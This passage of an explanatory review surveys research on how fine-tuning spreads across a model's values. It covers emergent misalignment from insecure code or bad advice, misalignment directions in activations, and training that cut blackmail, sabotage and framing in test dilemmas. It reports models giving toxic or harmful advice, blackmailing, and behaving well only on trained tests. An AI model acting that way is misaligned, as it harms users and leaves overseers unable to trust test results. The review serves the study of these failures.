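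Persona vectors also helped predict what happens when a model learns several values together. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the trained values into a conversation, as though the model had written it, and had the user ask for more. Models returned to their trained values more often when those values had similar persona vectors (ρ = 0.43), but the similarity of the values' descriptions had no clear relation to how often this happened.

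### Do different models organize values the same way?

Wentworth's hypothesis about natural abstractions is a reason to compare how separately trained models represent values. For each combination of base model and training method, Liu and colleagues measured how similar every pair of values was. These similarities had an average correlation of 0.84 across combinations, so two values that are close together in one model are usually close together in the others.

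The effects of training were also similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.76. Correlations were 0.87 to 0.94 between models that had the same kind of training, even across families and sizes, but only 0.58 to 0.69 between the two kinds of training, even for the same base model. The effects therefore varied more with the training method and data than with the model. Some of the agreement is probably due to the setup, since all models received the same data within each method and were tested with the same scenarios and judge.

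Models that learn from similar text can pick up the same associations between values, including mistaken ones, so agreement among models doesn't show that they match people's judgments. The arrangement of values they share also doesn't determine behavior, since it predicted the effects of training only moderately well. The values here were guidelines for an assistant, which cover only a small part of what people care about.

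The agreement is also weaker in the details. Liu and colleagues sorted 266 values from real conversations with Claude into broad groups such as "rigor" and "stewardship", once with an Olmo model and once with a Qwen model. The underlying similarities between values had a correlation of 0.82 across the two models, but the groups matched only modestly, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

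### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change behavior it wasn't meant to affect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

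The effect did not appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code presented as educational material. The educational version also taught models to write flawed code, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. It seems to matter whether the examples show an assistant harming its user.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, produced the effect more reliably by training models on subtly bad advice about subjects such as medicine, finance and extreme sports. All the models they tested became misaligned but still gave coherent answers. One model told doctors to perform unnecessary surgery for extra money. In another answer, a model called AI the superior choice because of its rationality.

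The rates of misaligned answers depend heavily on the model and the test. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models with medical, financial and sports training gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of prompts outside their training subject. In another study, an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice did so only 4.5 percent of the time.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. A handful of good examples seemed to undo it, but mostly because they differed in length from the bad ones. After matching the lengths, the researchers could push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. The spread is real, but claims about how permanent it is need to control for differences like this one.

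### Why is the broad rule easier to learn?

Training examples of bad medical advice fit at least two rules, "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about medicine, and otherwise behave as before". The three-feature system can have the same ambiguity. Suppose developers fine-tune it only on examples involving strangers, and train it to act exactly when acting does not benefit the person. It could learn to apply this rule to everyone, or to apply it only to strangers and keep following the intended rule for everyone else. Both fit the fine-tuning examples, because none of them involves a person who is not a stranger. The broad rule depends only on whether acting benefits the person, while the narrow rule also depends on whether the person is a stranger.

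Soligo and Turner's research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* examines which rule a real model learns, and why. After their model was trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

The researchers first tried to teach the narrow rule by mixing in good advice on other subjects. But the model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. They had to reduce the bad advice to a twelfth of the data to eliminate general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

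It worked better to add a direct penalty, during training on medical questions, for any change from the original model's answers in other domains. The penalty supplied the missing information about how to behave in those domains. The trained model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. A network can therefore represent the narrow rule of giving bad advice only on medical questions, even though ordinary training does not find it.

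With both kinds of solution available, Soligo and Turner could compare them:

- The broad solution is more efficient. It fits the training examples better with a smaller change to the model's weights.
- It is more stable. When the researchers added random noise to the learned weights, the narrow solution lost accuracy faster.
- Training returns to it. When they removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow rule and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned.

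In the full study, the broad solution also has more effect on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text for a given size of change.

This is unusually direct evidence about inductive bias in language models, but the efficiency comparison has a weakness. A commenter on the update pointed out that any additional penalty tends to worsen the fit to the training examples, which put the narrow solution at a disadvantage. The return to the broad rule is better evidence because the penalty was gone by then. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for alternatives. They did not find strong runs that fit the training data at least as well while remaining better aligned elsewhere.

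One possible explanation for the difference in fit is that the narrow rule has to recognize medical questions, and recognition can fail. Suppose the broad rule gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.15 bits per answer. The narrow rule does the same for the 95 percent of questions it recognizes as medical, but gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.01 for the rest. Its average loss is then about 0.48 bits, three times as much, mostly because of the few questions it fails to recognize. Questions about jaw pain might cause such failures, since they could be medical or dental. The researchers offered this explanation as a hypothesis. It predicts that models should be less confident in bad advice when a question is less clearly medical, which the researchers had not yet tested.

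Even if this explanation is right, it doesn't explain why "harmful" is available as a single, simple rule. Another commenter asked why bad medicine and bad politics should go together inside a model, comparing this to a child who learns to punch doctors and then also kicks cats. A plausible answer is that they go together in pretraining text, where a character who does one cruel thing is likely to do others. This agrees with the persona account by Marks and colleagues. But Soligo and colleagues acknowledge in the slides for their study that they did no pretraining experiments, that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they never tested whether those measures predict how a model will generalize from a new dataset.

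### One evil direction or many?

If emergent misalignment came from a single internal concept, developers could watch for it or remove it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this with a simplified set-up that changed only a small number of weights. They took the difference between the activations for misaligned and aligned answers as a "misalignment direction". Adding this direction to an ordinary model's activations made the model misbehave. Removing it from misaligned models largely restored good behavior, even when the direction came from a model with different training data. Directions from different models were similar, mostly scoring above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

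Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this similarity has limits. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of only −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3 percent.

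Format accounts for much of the difference. In the medical, financial and sports examples, a user always asks for advice. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The rate of misaligned answers was on average about half as high in code format as in advice format.

They also tested whether the spread is predictable. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, they had another model rate how evil the answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and rating across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the same models showed almost no such relation.

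That figure makes individual forecasts look better than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the network layer with the best result, although the pattern held across many layers. Still, the result rules out the simple idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character that behaves the same everywhere. Models instructed to be evil did not show this consistent decline with distance. The result is compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which the training data strengthens a bad character mostly in situations like those where it appeared.

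### Good examples and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, wanted good behavior to spread. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and tried several kinds of extra training. The amount of data is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
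| None | 22% |
| Correct behavior in dilemmas much like the tests (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 3% |
| More of the same (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| Similar advice, without a final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

Showing the model the right choice in situations nearly the same as the tests did surprisingly little. To get answers with ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model writing the answers extra instructions about ethics, then deleted those instructions before training. The advice data resembled the tests least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. But it worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas while using about a twenty-eighth as much text. In the final rewriting step, Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution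 more closely.

The difference was clearer outside these tests. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in a broader automated audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic had used test-like dilemmas to train its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it does show how training on a test can make the test useless for predicting misbehavior elsewhere.

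Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations also slightly improved results on the dilemmas.

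They conclude that models should learn why an action is right as well as which action to take. Their results support this, but the rewriting step could also have improved the answers in other ways, such as making them more careful or consistent. They are also unsure which features of the stories mattered. As in the Mythos 5 simulations, knowing the right answer was not enough, and the training did not make the model fully adopt the character it described. Models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

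Seven months later, a direct assessment from the same company was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues reported results for the most successful of many datasets, using a limited set of tests and mostly older, mid-sized or small models. Lindsey was describing alignment training more generally. Both also report the same failure, in which behavior improves where developers train it and stays much the same elsewhere. Lindsey says one reason for changing the team's priorities is the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

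Results on other companies' models are also mixed. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness improved behavior broadly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's open models, including better behavior when it was prompted to adopt a hostile persona. The effects were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their training data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

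### When does training spread?

How far training generalizes depends partly on superficial similarity between the training data and the test. Changing the format of bad advice roughly halved its effect, and adding tool descriptions to good conversations helped in tests with tools. But the advice data succeeded despite a large difference in format, so the content of the answers also matters, and judging by superficial similarity alone can mislead.

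The findings also raise the question of why training on a narrow set of bad examples can change behavior so widely when training on a narrow set of good ones often does not. One possible reason is that a trained assistant would have produced the good examples anyway. As an illustration, an invented prior over four kinds of assistant might give nearly all the probability to "good everywhere" and "good in chat but unreliable when acting alone", at odds of 9 to 1. "Harmful everywhere" has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and "harmful only about medicine" has 1 in a million.

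Good chat answers fit the first two kinds of assistant equally well, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many there are. Suppose each piece of bad medical advice is 100 times as likely from either harmful assistant as from the others. After five pieces, "harmful everywhere" has about 99 percent of the probability. It stays 100 times as likely as "harmful only about medicine" however many medical examples follow. Real fine-tuning may not work like this calculation, but if it does, that would explain why unexpected examples change a model more.

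*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Predictions based on a model's activations have been more accurate than intuition, both for how training on one value affects others and for where misbehavior will appear. Zhang and colleagues found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. But these methods mostly rank outcomes, and a developer would also need to know how large an effect will be and whether it will appear in a situation that nobody thought to test.

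Small details of a prompt can also make a model's behavior hard to predict. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question without changing its meaning, the average evil rating of a misaligned model's answers varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100. Distance from the training data had almost no relation to these changes. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own ratings on other prompts predicted them better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but developers can fit it only after they have trained the model and seen how it behaves.
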